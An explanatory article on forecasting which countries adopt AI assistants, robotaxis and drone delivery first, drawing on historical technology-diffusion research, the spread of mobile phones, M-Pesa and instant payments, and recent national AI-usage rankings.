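# Forecasting which countries deploy advanced AI first

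## What does it mean to forecast the order in which countries deploy AI?

New technologies reach some countries years before others, and governments, companies and researchers try to predict the order. In artificial intelligence, this covers products as different as general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT or Claude, self-driving cars, delivery drones, and software used internally by companies and ministries. A forecast of order predicts which countries will have one of these in real use early and which will have it late. It is narrower than a forecast of when the technology will work at all. Someone can be badly wrong about the year of the first driverless taxi and still be right that the United States would have one before Germany.

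So far, different kinds of AI have reached countries in different orders. Ranking countries by income works well for AI assistants, since the countries that use them most are mostly rich. For the first quarter of 2026, Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) put the share of people aged 15 to 64 who had used a generative AI product (one that produces text, images or code) at 70.1 percent in the United Arab Emirates, 63.4 percent in Singapore and just under half in Norway, Ireland and France. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say the share of people using AI probably remains below 10 percent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Paid driverless taxis appeared first in China and the United States, though the United States came 21st in Microsoft's ranking. Ranking by income fails for drone delivery, which first reached national scale in Rwanda, a poor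 country.

### Arrival and use

Deployment is the real use of a system by the public, firms or government, as opposed to a test or a demonstration. A company is testing an automated car when it drives its own engineers around a city, and has deployed it once any resident can order and pay for a ride. Companies often begin with invited passengers or free rides, so a forecaster has to decide whether those count as deployment.

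Researchers who study how technologies spread measure adoption lag and intensity of use separately. The adoption lag is the number of years between a technology's invention and its first real use in a given country. Intensity of use is how much the country uses the technology once it has arrived, usually per person or per unit of output. Countries also differ in how quickly they move from first use to heavy use. The *World Intellectual Property Report 2026*, published by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, found that genetically modified cotton took about ten years to reach 80 percent of cotton cropland in the United States but only five in South Africa, partly because South Africa had streamlined its approvals.

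The adoption lag has almost vanished for software delivered over the internet. The telegraph and the automobile took around four decades to reach countries around the world, according to WIPO, but ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days of its release in November 2022. Countries' use of AI assistants therefore has to be ranked by intensity rather than adoption lag. Most countries have no driverless taxis, however, so they tie at zero on intensity, and the date of the first service is about the only way to rank them.

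### What "first" can mean

"First" might refer to the earliest paid service, the highest use per person or the largest total, and the choice changes the answer. OpenAI has used its own records to compare how countries use ChatGPT. In its *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), the United States and India have the most users, while Singapore and the Netherlands have the largest share of the population using it. OpenAI also measured how much reasoning the model does for each Plus subscriber, as a gauge of how demanding people's requests are, and Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam rank highest. OpenAI points out that the plan's price of 20 dollars a month is a larger part of income in poorer countries, so subscribers there may be unusually heavy users.

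India's position depends heavily on the measure. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude assistant, ranks India second to the United States in total Claude use. It also divides each country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population, so a score of 1 means the two shares are equal. Singapore scores 4.6, while India scores 0.27, or about a quarter of the use its population would suggest.

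Some of the puzzle about the United States comes from mixing these measures. It ranks 21st by the share of people who use AI but first by total users, and a taxi company choosing where to launch probably cares more about market size than about that share. Rwanda is harder to explain, since it leads on neither income nor size.

### Software, machines and internal systems

An AI assistant runs in distant data centres, so a company can offer it in a new country without building anything there. Its use there then depends on whether the company chooses to serve the country, whether the government allows it, and whether people have an internet connection, speak a language it supports and have a reason to use it. One measure of use, OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), ranks countries by messages sent per person but leaves out those where OpenAI does not operate.

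The adoption lag still runs to years for machines that act in public space, such as driverless cars and delivery drones, because expanding to each new place takes money and time. Operators need a local fleet, a depot, maintenance staff and permission to operate, and the machines can injure people who never agreed to use them.

Outsiders find it hard to count the systems that firms and governments use internally, such as warehouse robots, a tax office's fraud checks, or AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with tools and little supervision. OpenAI's ranking by messages covers only accounts that individuals generally manage, so a country whose companies use AI heavily through corporate accounts will look less advanced than it is. One buyer can also raise AI use across a whole country at once, as when OpenAI's agreement with Estonia put its education version of ChatGPT into every secondary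 school there.

Most of the argument about order concerns the machines, and for cars it depends on their level of automation. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the human driver must watch the road throughout. At Level 3, the car drives itself in some conditions, but a human must be ready to take over when the car signals. At Level 4, the car drives itself within a limited area or set of conditions, with no human ready to take over. Level 5 would remove those limits. A robotaxi is a Level 4 vehicle that carries paying passengers.

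The limit in that definition makes the city the natural unit for robotaxi deployment. A company picks a set of streets, maps them, tests on them and opens a service that runs only there. Service in the United States began in the suburbs of Phoenix, and years later most Americans still could not use a robotaxi. If a forecast asks only about a first service, a country with one such district and a country with service in thirty cities both count as having deployed robotaxis.

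Counting a country from its first city launch also favours large countries. Suppose every big city had an independent 2 percent chance of an early launch. A country with 50 such cities would then have a 64 percent chance of hosting at least one launch (1 − 0.98⁵⁰), and a country with five would have about a 10 percent chance. Real launches are far from independent, because a company tends to expand near places where it already has staff and permits. Still, the United States and China may lead partly because they have more cities where a launch could happen. Forecasters use countries despite this bias because wage and income figures are national, as are many of the relevant laws. For drone delivery in a small country with one health service, the country may be the right unit.

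### What might set the order

Seven possible causes of earlier deployment come up repeatedly. Richer households and firms can pay for a new service sooner. AI needs electricity and a good connection, and vehicles also need usable roads. Where wages are high, a machine that replaces a worker saves more money. Permits determine whether a drone or a driverless car may legally operate. Liability rules determine who pays after a crash, and a company may avoid places where its liability is unclear or expensive. A system trained mostly on data from one country's language or streets tends to work worse elsewhere, and Microsoft attributes part of the recent growth in Japan and South Korea to models that had improved in Japanese and Korean. Finally, a handful of companies and governments supply the technology, and they choose whom to serve.

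These causes are difficult to tell apart because they often occur together. Rich countries tend to have high wages, reliable power and plenty of data, and suppliers like to sell there. For AI assistants, a theory based on income and one based on infrastructure therefore produce nearly the same list of countries, so the list can't be used to tell which theory is right. Countries where some causes favor early deployment and others hinder it are more informative, such as a poor country with a willing regulator, or a rich one with high wages but no legal route for driverless cars.

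### How to score a forecast of order

A forecast of order usually takes the form of a ranked list. It may be a readiness index, which ranks countries by a weighted sum of indicators that its makers take as signs of preparedness for a technology, or it may rank them by a single figure such as income per person. To check the list against events, one first splits the countries into an early group and a late group, using a fixed threshold and date. One then takes every possible pair of one early and one late country and counts the pairs in which the forecast ranked the early country higher. The result is the share of pairs in the right order:

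share = (R + T/2) / (E × L)

Here R is the number of pairs in the right order, T the number of pairs that the forecast left tied, E the number of early countries and L the number of late ones. A perfect forecast scores 1 and a perfectly backward one scores 0. A random list averages 0.5, because either member of a pair is equally likely to be ranked first. This score is also called the area under the ROC curve, or AUC.

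Suppose a forecaster ranks five invented countries by how soon each will have a paid robotaxi service, and uses the end of 2030 as the dividing line.

| Country | Forecast rank | First paid service | Group at end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arvel | 1 | 2027 | Early |
| Brenna | 2 | 2031 | Late |
| Corvia | 3 | 2033 | Late |
| Dunmar | 4 | 2029 | Early |
| Estova | 5 | None by 2035 | Late |

Pairing each of the two early countries with each of the three late ones gives six pairs. The forecast correctly ranked Arvel above all three late countries. It ranked Dunmar correctly above Estova but incorrectly below Brenna and Corvia. It got four of the six pairs right, for a score of 0.67.

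It is hard to tell whether 0.67 is a good score with so few countries. The two early countries can occupy ten pairs of places in a list of five, and four of those arrangements score 0.67 or better. A random list would therefore do at least this well 40 percent of the time, and one random list in ten would be perfect. The same problem affects forecasts about robotaxis, since only a few countries have any. The score also treats a lead of one year the same as a lead of ten, and it ignores the order within each group, so putting Arvel ahead of Dunmar does not raise the score.

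A forecaster who could pick the dividing date afterwards could raise the score. Choosing the end of 2028 would make Arvel the only early country and raise the score to 1, while choosing the end of 2031 would put Brenna in the early group and give 0.83. The forecaster could just as easily raise the score by keeping the original date and adding three very poor countries that nobody expects to have robotaxis soon at the bottom of the list. There would then be twelve pairs, ten of them right, and the score would rise to 0.83, although the forecaster would have learned nothing about Brenna, Corvia or Dunmar. The forecaster therefore has to specify the countries, measure, threshold and date before the outcome is known.

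The same problem arises with real figures. According to Microsoft, 28.3 percent of working-age Americans used generative AI in the second half of 2025 and 31.3 percent in the first quarter of 2026. The United States therefore counts as late in the first period and early in the second if the threshold is 30 percent, but late in both if it is 40 percent. Rankings by messages per person also change. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica climbed the most places in a single quarter.

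A score above 0.5 is also too easy a target when the list mixes rich and poor countries, because ranking them by wealth alone will beat chance on AI assistants. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, found a strong correlation between use and GDP across 147 economies, and Anthropic (2026) reports that GDP per person explains much of the unevenness in the use of Claude. A more elaborate theory is useful only if it beats the income ranking on the same countries and the same date.

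The outcome data can also make a forecast look more accurate than it is. Microsoft lacks enough data to estimate use directly in some countries, so it gives them the average for their region. According to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026), this is why several countries in Sub-Saharan Africa have identical values. A forecast that relied on region would look accurate there because Microsoft filled the gaps by region. Microsoft also adjusts its estimates for internet penetration, so a test of whether internet access predicts AI use would partly detect that adjustment.

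## Do the same countries usually adopt new technologies first?

For two centuries, countries that adopted one technology early have usually adopted the next one early too. Rich countries have tended to get new technologies before poor ones and to use them more heavily afterwards, so "rich countries first" is the baseline forecast for AI. This baseline is fairly good at separating rich countries from poor ones, but much worse at predicting the order among rich countries. It also seems to predict how heavily countries use a technology better than when they get it.

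### Hybrid corn and the S-curve

The standard picture of how a technology spreads comes from American cornfields. The economist Zvi Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, studied why some parts of the United States took up hybrid seed so much sooner and more fully than others. Farmers in parts of Iowa were planting a tenth of their corn acreage with it by 1936, while farmers in parts of Alabama and Georgia did not reach that level until after 1948. Griliches fitted the same kind of S-shaped curve to each state and to smaller districts within the states. A few farmers try the seed at first, then many switch within a few years, and the last ones follow slowly. The formula is called the logistic curve:

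Y(t) = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

Y(t) is the share of potential users who have adopted by year t, or here the share of corn acreage. K is the ceiling, the share the technology reaches in the long run. The parameter b is the speed of adoption, and a places the curve in time. For a given speed, a lower a means a later start. Adoption rises fastest at t = −a/b, when it has reached half its ceiling.

Suppose one district has a ceiling of 90 percent, a speed of 0.5 and an a of −5, counting years from the first sale of the seed. It reaches 7 percent in year 5, 45 percent in year 10 and 83 percent in year 15. A neighbouring district with the same ceiling, a speed of 1 and an a of −12 reaches 45 percent two years later, in year 12. It overtakes the first district in year 14, so which district ranks "first" depends on the year of comparison.

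The corn data also show that the order of adoption depends on sellers as well as buyers. Southern farmers adopted hybrid corn late partly because good hybrids for the South began to appear only in the mid-1940s, while good hybrids for the Corn Belt were on sale in the early 1930s.

An S-curve of this kind counts adopters, so a firm where one clerk has a computer counts the same as a firm where everybody does. The curve fits poorly once the data include intensity of use. Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *Technology Diffusion*, describe a test in which the logistic curve failed to fit 53 percent of 3,921 country-technology pairs. Often there was no fixed ceiling, since use of technologies such as cars and air freight kept growing. In Tanzania, the population grew faster than the number of cars, so the fitted curve showed car use declining.

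### One curve, shifted sideways and down

The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn replaced the S-curve with a model in which every country follows the same path, starting at a different time. If one plots the logarithm of a technology's use against the year, the curves for different countries have much the same shape. Comin later added a second difference with Martí Mestieri: some countries' curves also sit lower. A simplified version of the formula is:

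ln(use) = A + g·t + c·ln(t − τ − D)

Here t is the current year, τ the year of invention and D the adoption lag, so t − τ − D is the number of years since the technology arrived in the country. The logarithm makes use grow quickly just after arrival and more slowly later, and g adds a steady trend. The values of g and c are the same for every country, and only D and A differ. A longer lag D moves a country's curve to the right, and a lower A moves it down, so use is lower at every date, including in the long run. The full model also accounts for income and wages, because richer countries buy more of most things and higher wages make goods more expensive to produce.

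Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a background paper for WIPO's 2026 report, note that Vietnam had as many computers per person in 1994 as the United States had in 1980. This 14-year lag could have arisen in two ways. Perhaps computers arrived in Vietnam 14 years late and then spread along the American path. The lag would then stay at 14 years, and Vietnam would reach the 1990 American level in 2004. Or perhaps computers arrived on time but remained scarce, at a tenth of American use, say. The lag would then be the time American use had taken to grow tenfold, which would lengthen as American growth slowed. Distinguishing these cases requires data on computer use over many years, because a single comparison is consistent with both.

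Researchers estimate the lag from how sharply a country's curve is still bending, because the curve bends most soon after the technology arrives. If c is 1, the logarithmic term raises use by 20 percent between the fifth and sixth years after arrival, but by only 2 percent between the fiftieth and fifty-first. Comin and Hobijn fit the formula to American data first, keep the resulting g and c, and then estimate D for each other country. Their 2008 draft of *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* uses this method to date the arrival of steam and motor ships to 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. The first American steamboat patent dates from 1788, so even the United States had a lag of 25 years.

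### Two centuries of estimates

Three studies have applied versions of this model to progressively more technologies. The first was published as *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010). *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) added the estimates of intensity, and Fink and colleagues then added mobile networks, electric cars, and wind and solar power.

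| Study | Technologies | Countries | Average adoption lag | Intensity in poorer countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comin and Hobijn | 15 | 166 | 45 years | Not estimated |
| Comin and Mestieri | 25 | 139 | 42 years | 47% of the Western level |
| Fink and colleagues | 31 | 139 | 41 years | 53% of the advanced-economy level |

Adoption lags have long been falling, which the averages don't show. Fink and colleagues give a lag of 50 years for technologies from before 1950 and 15 years for those from after 2000. The second figure may be too high, since they estimate 7 years for 3G mobile networks and 2 years for 4G, the only post-2000 technologies in their data. The decline began before the internet. In their 2008 draft, Comin and Hobijn found that technologies invented ten years later had adoption lags about four years shorter, both before and after 1950.

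Comin and Mestieri found that poor countries gradually caught up in how early they got new technologies but fell further behind in how intensively they used them, which they think explains much of the widening income gap of the twentieth century. The percentages in the table are relative to GDP, so a poor country at 53 percent intensity uses far less than 53 percent as much per person. Fink and colleagues find that mobile networks reversed the trend, with developing economies at 135 percent of the advanced level for 4G. But their 4G data count everyone within reach of a network, including people who have no phone or can't afford to use one much.

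### How far the order carries over

The same countries repeatedly lead in how much they use new technologies. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006), in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, compared about 115 technologies in more than 150 countries and found that the rankings of countries were very highly correlated from one technology to another. Their *World Technology Usage Lags*, from the same year, measured how many years each country was behind the United States in its use of ten technologies. Countries far behind on electricity in 1950 tended to be far behind on personal computers in 2002. Most of the countries that had overtaken the United States in mobile phones by 2000 had been less than 50 years behind it in telephones in 1960.

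The telephone comparison comes closest to a real forecast, because someone could have drawn up that ranking in 1960, before mobile phones were on sale anywhere. The forecast would have been far off for some countries. South Korea was 48 years behind the United States in electricity in 1950 but only 2 years behind in computers in 2002. Over the same period, Singapore went from 42 years behind to level, Hong Kong from 44 to 5, and Ireland from 36 to 5. All four grew rich in between. Latin American countries moved the other way, adopting technologies from before 1950 sooner than the average country and later ones more slowly. A country's position on recent technologies is therefore a better guide to AI adoption than its position a lifetime ago.

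For AI assistants, which reached almost every country at once, the baseline predicts the heaviest use in rich countries where people already use computers and the internet a lot. The correlation with GDP that Misra and colleagues found fits this. For robotaxis, the baseline predicts arrival in rich countries before poor ones. But it doesn't identify which of several dozen rich countries would be first, and China, which already has robotaxis, is not among the richest.

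### Countries with similar incomes

The United States has been the technological leader for much of the past two centuries, but it has often trailed countries of similar or lower income in using new technologies. In 2000, according to Comin and colleagues, 28 of 145 countries had more mobile phones per person, including Japan, South Korea, Slovenia, the Czech Republic and most of Western Europe. Two years later, Australia, Canada, Denmark, Singapore and Sweden had more internet users per person. This history makes the United States' 21st place in Microsoft's ranking of AI use less surprising.

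What separates such countries is less clear, though schooling and trade are two candidates. In Comin and Hobijn's 2006 version of *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, which covered 19 technologies in 21 countries, long lags were mostly associated with low educational attainment and little openness to trade. Those factors cannot explain everything, and some differences are specific to one technology. Hong Kong and Singapore, both rich trading cities, have the same estimated lags for personal computers (14 years) and the internet (7 years), but Hong Kong got mobile phones three years earlier. A forecaster could not have predicted that difference from the two cities' general level of development, but might have done so from local decisions about licences, networks or prices, which a ranking by income leaves out.

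### How well does the baseline hold up?

A country's record predicts arrival dates less well than the high correlations in technology use suggest. In Fink and colleagues' estimates, the technology alone accounts for 58 percent of the variation in adoption lags. A forecaster ranking countries for a given technology is concerned only with the other 42 percent. A country's general tendency to be early or late accounts for about 14 of those 42 percentage points, or a third. The same calculation on the figures in Comin and Hobijn's 2008 draft gives about a half. The rest is a mix of estimation errors and countries being early with one technology and late with another.

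Those errors are considerable, and nobody could have made the estimates in advance. The method needs a long run of data to detect the bend in the curve, so it dates an arrival years or decades after the event. Comin and Hobijn had to discard nearly a third of their results because the model dated adoption more than ten years before the technology was invented, and Fink and colleagues could use only 1,275 of 2,233 pairs of country and technology. For the telephone they kept 49 of 139 countries. Some of the failures were in African countries that had gone through decolonisation or civil war, and others were in countries whose records began long after the technology arrived. Comin and Hobijn suspect that these gaps make their average lag for poor countries too short, because the oldest and slowest technologies are the most likely to be missing there.

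The link between income and early adoption also doesn't show that income is the cause. In estimating the lags, Comin and Hobijn assume that income affects adoption and that no single technology has much effect on a country's income. But they find that differences in adoption across many technologies together account for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries, so some countries are rich partly because they adopted early. Schooling or good government might also produce both wealth and early adoption. A forecaster can use the correlation without knowing its cause, as long as it lasts. It is most likely to fail in a country that became rich for an unrelated reason, such as oil, or in a poor country whose government removes a particular obstacle, as Rwanda's did for delivery drones.

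Finally, as adoption lags shrink, the gaps between countries shrink too, which leaves less of an order to predict. Fink and colleagues estimate that cars reached the tenth percentile of countries 12 years after their invention and the ninetieth percentile 66 years after, a spread of 54 years. For 4G, the figures are −1 and 4 years. The negative lag puts 4G's arrival before its invention, so the model's error is about as large as the differences between countries.

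Electric cars suggest that machines have this problem too, even though they still take years to arrive. Their average lag is 37 years, counted from a 1973 General Motors prototype, but the tenth and ninetieth percentiles are only two years apart. The data cover just 26 countries, and the latest adopters may well be missing. Even so, a technology can take decades to become usable and then reach many countries almost together. If robotaxis spread like that among rich countries, the order could depend on a single permit or one company's launch schedule.

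## Were forecasts about phones, mobile money and online services right?

Forecasters generally expected phones and electronic payments to reach rich countries first and poor countries much later. They had the order roughly right for mobile phones but badly underestimated how fast they would spread. Mobile money, a way of sending cash by phone, spread fastest in some of the poorest countries. Rich countries led in card payments, but Brazilians now make far more instant bank transfers per person than the French or the Japanese. Several of these surprises are cases of leapfrogging, where a poorer country adopts a new technology early because it never built the older one. Few people predicted which countries would leapfrog, although it is easy to recognise afterwards.

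### Mobile phones

Around 2000, people called the gap between rich and poor countries in access to phones, computers and the internet the "digital divide". Some African governments still planned to close the telephone gap with landlines. Ghana licensed a second national operator in 1996 and required it to install 50,000 new lines within three years, according to *African telecoms* from ITU, the UN telecommunications agency. Fifteen years later, Ghana had 20 million mobile connections. Across Africa, mobile phones overtook landlines in 2001, and ITU's *African Telecommunication Indicators 2004* shows 6.2 mobile subscribers per 100 people by 2003, compared with 3.0 for landlines.

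Forecasters who did expect mobile phone use to grow underestimated the growth. In Kenya, more than 770,000 people signed up in under two years. The head of Safaricom, one of the two operators, told Government Technology that the total would pass a million by the end of the year, more than double the forecasts. In 2005 the research service WCIS predicted 248 million African subscribers by 2010, according to MForum's *Africa has hit the 100 million mark*. Africa had about 620 million connections in 2011, according to *Africa Mobile Observatory 2011* from GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body. That count is a year later and includes some people twice because they had two SIM cards, but for the forecast to have been right, Africa would have had to add some 370 million connections in a single year.

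WCIS had named privatisation, competition and cheap handsets as reasons for growth but still got the scale wrong. Forecasters made the same mistake outside poor countries. South Africa's operators once estimated their total potential market at 26 to 33 million subscribers, according to World Wide Worx's *Cellular industry overstated by more than 20%*. The country had 59 million connections in 2011.

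Mobile phones spread quickly because state telephone monopolies had left most people without a line. Nigeria had about 500,000 landlines for 140 million people, according to Newswise's *Africa Calling*, and gained 19 million mobile subscribers within a few years of 2000. One mast could serve everybody in range without a wire to each home. Customers could also buy credit in advance in small amounts, without a bank account or a contract, and ITU described Africa as the most prepaid market in the world. Competition also helped, as mobile use in Africa grew significantly faster between 1987 and 2000 in markets with two or three operators than under a monopoly.

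Ranking African countries by income would still have put them in nearly the right order for mobile subscriptions. *An Empirical Examination of Why Mobile Money Schemes Ignite* (Evans and Pirchio, 2015) lists income and mobile subscriptions per person in 2013 for 12 African countries. The six countries with more than 0.7 subscriptions per person were also the six richest, so income separates the two groups perfectly, a score of 1. With the dividing line at 0.9 subscriptions, the score is 0.88. Poor countries got phones much sooner than forecasters had expected, but the richer ones among them were still ahead.

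### M-Pesa in Kenya

Safaricom launched M-Pesa, its mobile money service, in March 2007. A customer signs up at a local shop that acts as an agent and hands over cash. The agent moves the same amount of electronic money to the customer's phone account. The customer sends it to another phone number, and the recipient exchanges it for cash at a nearby agent. A bank holds the pooled cash, but neither person needs a bank account.

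According to VoxDev's research review *Mobile Money*, researchers have credited M-Pesa's success to strong branding, clear prices, free deposits and letting users send money to people who hadn't signed up. Evans and Pirchio stress a problem every mobile money service faces. Sending money is useful only if recipients can find an agent, and shops will work as agents only if there are enough customers. A service that grows too slowly loses its early users, while one that reaches critical mass attracts more people because so many already use it. M-Pesa reached critical mass in 11 months. By its seventh year, Kenya had 48 mobile money agents per 10,000 adults, compared with about two in India and one in South Africa after similar periods.

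Most mobile money users are still in Africa. GSMA's annual survey, *The State of the Industry Report on Mobile Money 2026* (Storchi, 2026), counts 347 services in 102 countries in 2025. It includes only services that are open to people without bank accounts and have agents outside bank branches, which excludes ordinary banking apps.

| Region | Registered accounts | Accounts used in the past 30 days | Value of transactions |
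|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 1.2 billion | 341 million | $1.4 trillion |
| South Asia | 473 million | 110 million | $304 billion |
| East Asia and the Pacific | 455 million | 100 million | $277 billion |
| Middle East and North Africa | 86 million | 17 million | $62 billion |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 58 million | 18 million | $39 billion |
| Europe and Central Asia | 21 million | 6 million | $9 billion |
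| World | 2.3 billion | 593 million | $2.1 trillion |

Use varies greatly within Africa too. East Africa has 193 million active accounts and Southern Africa only 5 million.

### M-Pesa in South Africa and India

South Africa looked like a good next market because it was richer than Kenya and had more phones. Vodacom, the country's largest network, launched M-Pesa there in 2010 and aimed for 10 million users. BBC's *Why M-Pesa failed in South Africa* gives the deadline as three years, while Quartz's *Vodacom has given up on revolutionary mobile money service M-Pesa* gives it as five. The first version attracted about 100,000 users. Herman Singh, who managed Vodacom's 2014 relaunch, told MIT Technology Review that the first version had been a "carbon clone" of the Kenyan service and did not suit South African customers. The relaunch did little better. Vodacom had a million registered users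 but only 76,000 active ones when it decided to close the service, which ended on 30 June 2016.

TechCentral reported that Vodacom's chief executive blamed the closure on South Africa's "high levels of financial inclusion". About 75 percent of adults had bank accounts, according to a survey cited by the BBC, so most people already had another way to send money.

India seemed more promising, because far fewer people had bank accounts. In September 2013, the website Dazeinfo ran a headline, cited by Evans and Pirchio, that India could surpass Kenya in mobile money. Vodafone launched M-Pesa there the same year, but the service closed in July 2019, according to TelecomLead's *Vodafone closes M-Pesa mobile banking business in India*. Vodafone's Indian company had planned to merge M-Pesa into a payments bank, which mainly handles deposits and transfers, but the bank shut down after about 17 months.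 In Business Standard's *Vodafone Idea to shut m-pesa biz*, the chief executive blamed changes to the rules for payments banks and the poor state of the telecoms industry. India's central bank cancelled M-Pesa's licence in September 2019 after the company gave it up.

Indians started paying by phone in huge numbers, but through a system other than M-Pesa. A forecaster in 2013 could have been right that India would soon rely on phone payments but wrong that M-Pesa would provide them.

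### Instant payments and cards

An instant payment system moves money between accounts at different banks within seconds. South Korea had the first in 2001, and more than 120 were running by 2025 (Center for Financial Inclusion, *Who Pays for Instant Payments?*, 2025). India launched UPI (the Unified Payments Interface) in 2016, and Brazil launched Pix in 2020. In the first half of 2026, UPI handled 86.7 percent of India's payments by number (Reserve Bank figures in IANS, *UPI accounts for 86.7 pc of India's payment transaction volumes*, 2026), and Pix handled 55.2 percent of Brazil's (Morales, *Brazil's Pix Handles 55% of All Payments*, 2026). Such counts normally leave out cash.

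Brazil had 298 instant payments per person in 2024, the most of the countries compared in *Tap a card, pay by phone, but cash still holds its own* (Aksonthung, Kosse and Mustafi, 2026). South Korea followed with 189 and Argentina with 149. Japan had 17 and France 9.

MasterCard's *The Global Journey From Cash to Cashless* (2013) came close to a forecast. It scored 33 countries on their readiness to give up cash, based on access to banking, the retail trade, technology and economic conditions. Japan scored 75, France 74, Brazil 43 and India 29. A forecaster who used these scores to predict instant payments would have put Japan and France well ahead of Brazil.

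MasterCard had chosen its indicators by looking at countries that already used little cash. Those were mostly rich countries with well-developed banks and card networks, so the index measured how closely a country resembled them. The possibility that a government might build a new system from scratch added little to a country's score. MasterCard noticed that its scores failed to explain China, which scored only 43 but was moving away from cash faster than any other country studied. It attributed this to the Chinese government. It also singled out Kenya as an exception because of M-Pesa.

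The index was a better guide to card payments, which were MasterCard's business. A card payment requires a buyer with a bank account and a shop with a terminal connected to the banks. In 2024, people in advanced economies made an average of 361 card payments each, compared with 95 in emerging and developing economies, according to Aksonthung and colleagues. Their data for the second group come mostly from large middle-income countries, so the gap with the poorest countries is probably wider.

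In India and Brazil, the state made the new instant payment systems attractive. Both must be free for individuals, whereas Brazilian banks had charged significant fees for transfers to other banks, according to the Atlantic Council's *Fast payments in action*. *Fast payments*, a cross-country analysis by the Bank for International Settlements, links higher use per person to central bank ownership and to letting companies other than banks take part. Cornelli, Frost and colleagues found that, in 95 countries from 2012 to 2022, people used more finance apps after an instant payment system launched, especially in lower-income economies. These findings are correlations, and central banks may have been more willing to build systems where people were ready to use them.

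### Could anyone have picked the countries beforehand?

Four conditions recur in these cases: the older service was missing or bad, people already had a cheap device, the regulator let newcomers in, and one provider was large enough to bring in users quickly. Evans and Pirchio found eight countries where mobile money had grown explosively and eight where it had failed, and their data allow a rough test of the first three conditions. The table shows how well different rankings would have separated the two groups.

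| Countries ranked first | Share of pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| Richer countries | 0.29 |
| Poorer countries | 0.71 |
| Countries where fewer adults had bank accounts | 0.32 |
| Countries with more mobile subscriptions per person | 0.34 |
| Countries with lighter regulation of mobile money | 0.88 |

The rankings by income and by bank accounts each leave out one successful country for lack of data. The figures for income, phones and accounts date from 2011 or 2013, after most of the launches, so a forecaster at the time would have had slightly different numbers.

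Ranking countries by how few people have bank accounts does worse than chance at predicting where mobile money succeeds, which counts against the simplest version of leapfrogging. Mobile money failed in Madagascar, where 5.5 percent of adults had an account, and succeeded in Kenya, where 42 percent did. Some of those Kenyans may have opened accounts after M-Pesa arrived, but GSMA's *What factors predict success for mobile money?* also reports the fastest growth in countries with a medium level of account ownership. Phone ownership doesn't distinguish the successes from the failures, because phones were common almost everywhere. People needed phones to use mobile money, but having more of them did not make success more likely.

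Regulation separates the groups best, and a forecaster could have read the rules. South Africa's central bank had set out a bank-led approach in 2006, four years before M-Pesa arrived there. India had required banks to lead such services since 2008, five years before M-Pesa launched there. Kenya let a phone company run M-Pesa and did not issue specific regulations until 2013. According to GSMA's *Mobilising Money Through Enabling Regulation*, an early comparison of Kenya and South Africa led researchers to suspect that middle-income countries would have less open rules. Vodacom still went ahead with its target of 10 million users.

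The score of 0.88 is still too high. Evans and Pirchio already knew how mobile money had fared in each country when they judged how strict its rules were. They also say they can't separate the effect of light regulation from that of poor infrastructure. There are exceptions too. Bangladesh allowed only bank-led services, yet mobile money took off there. Côte d'Ivoire and Burkina Faso have the same central bank and the same rules on electronic money, and their first services started in the same month of 2008, but only Côte d'Ivoire's took off.

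Kenya and South Africa both had a dominant provider, so that doesn't explain why mobile money did better in Kenya. Vodafone owned a large stake in both Safaricom and Vodacom, which were leading networks selling much the same product. Safaricom's size probably helped it recruit agents and customers, but Vodacom's size couldn't create demand among people who already had bank accounts.

Outcomes were hardest to predict where the state built the service. A forecaster could have correctly inferred from India's bank-led rules that M-Pesa would struggle there, but the same central bank then launched UPI. The forecaster could also have followed the bank's plans in the years before 2016, but they would have been weak evidence that UPI would succeed, since few of the more than one hundred other instant payment systems that now exist have done as well.

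Early results after a launch were a useful guide to later success. In countries where mobile money grew explosively, it took off after a median of 17 months, and always within four years. In the failed cases, services had been running for a median of 63 months. Evans and Pirchio concluded that such services take off quickly or not at all, though some of their verdicts may have come too soon. They counted Nigeria and Burkina Faso as failures and Ghana as a weak success, but by 2025 West Africa had 104 million active accounts, more than any other part of Africa except East Africa.

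## Which countries use AI assistants most, and what predicts it?

People use AI assistants most in rich countries with many office workers, and the United Arab Emirates and Singapore are far ahead of the rest. Microsoft estimates that 73.3 percent of people aged 15 to 64 in the Emirates and 64.3 percent in Singapore used a generative AI product in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 18.8 percent worldwide (Nam 2026, *S. Korea ranks 12th in global AI adoption*). Income and the white-collar share (the fraction of workers in managerial, professional, technical and clerical jobs) account for much of the difference between countries. They are much less useful for ranking rich countries against each other, and neither predicts that the Emirates would rank first.

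### The latest ranking

The top eleven countries on Microsoft's list were the same, in the same order, in the second half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. Ranks mean less further down, where many countries have nearly the same figure. The United States, Denmark, Germany and Poland ranked 21st to 24th in the first quarter, all within 0.3 percentage points of each other. 凤凰网's *微软报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of the second-quarter edition, lists the United States as still 21st, at 33.0 percent.

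South Korea has moved much faster than the others, rising from 18th in the second half of 2025, with 30.7 percent, to 12th by the second quarter of 2026, with 40.6 percent. Microsoft links the start of this rise to OpenAI's GPT-5, one of the models with better Korean. Japan is also growing quickly, but from a low base. In the first quarter it ranked 48th with 22.5 percent, two places behind South Africa (23.1 percent, according to IT-Online), though a ranking by income would put Japan ahead.

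Microsoft also reports that the gap in AI use between the "Global North" of advanced economies and the "Global South" of emerging ones grew from 9.8 percentage points in the first half of 2025 to 12.6 in the second quarter of 2026. But use grew by about a quarter in both groups, so people in the North remained about 1.8 times as likely to use AI as people in the South.

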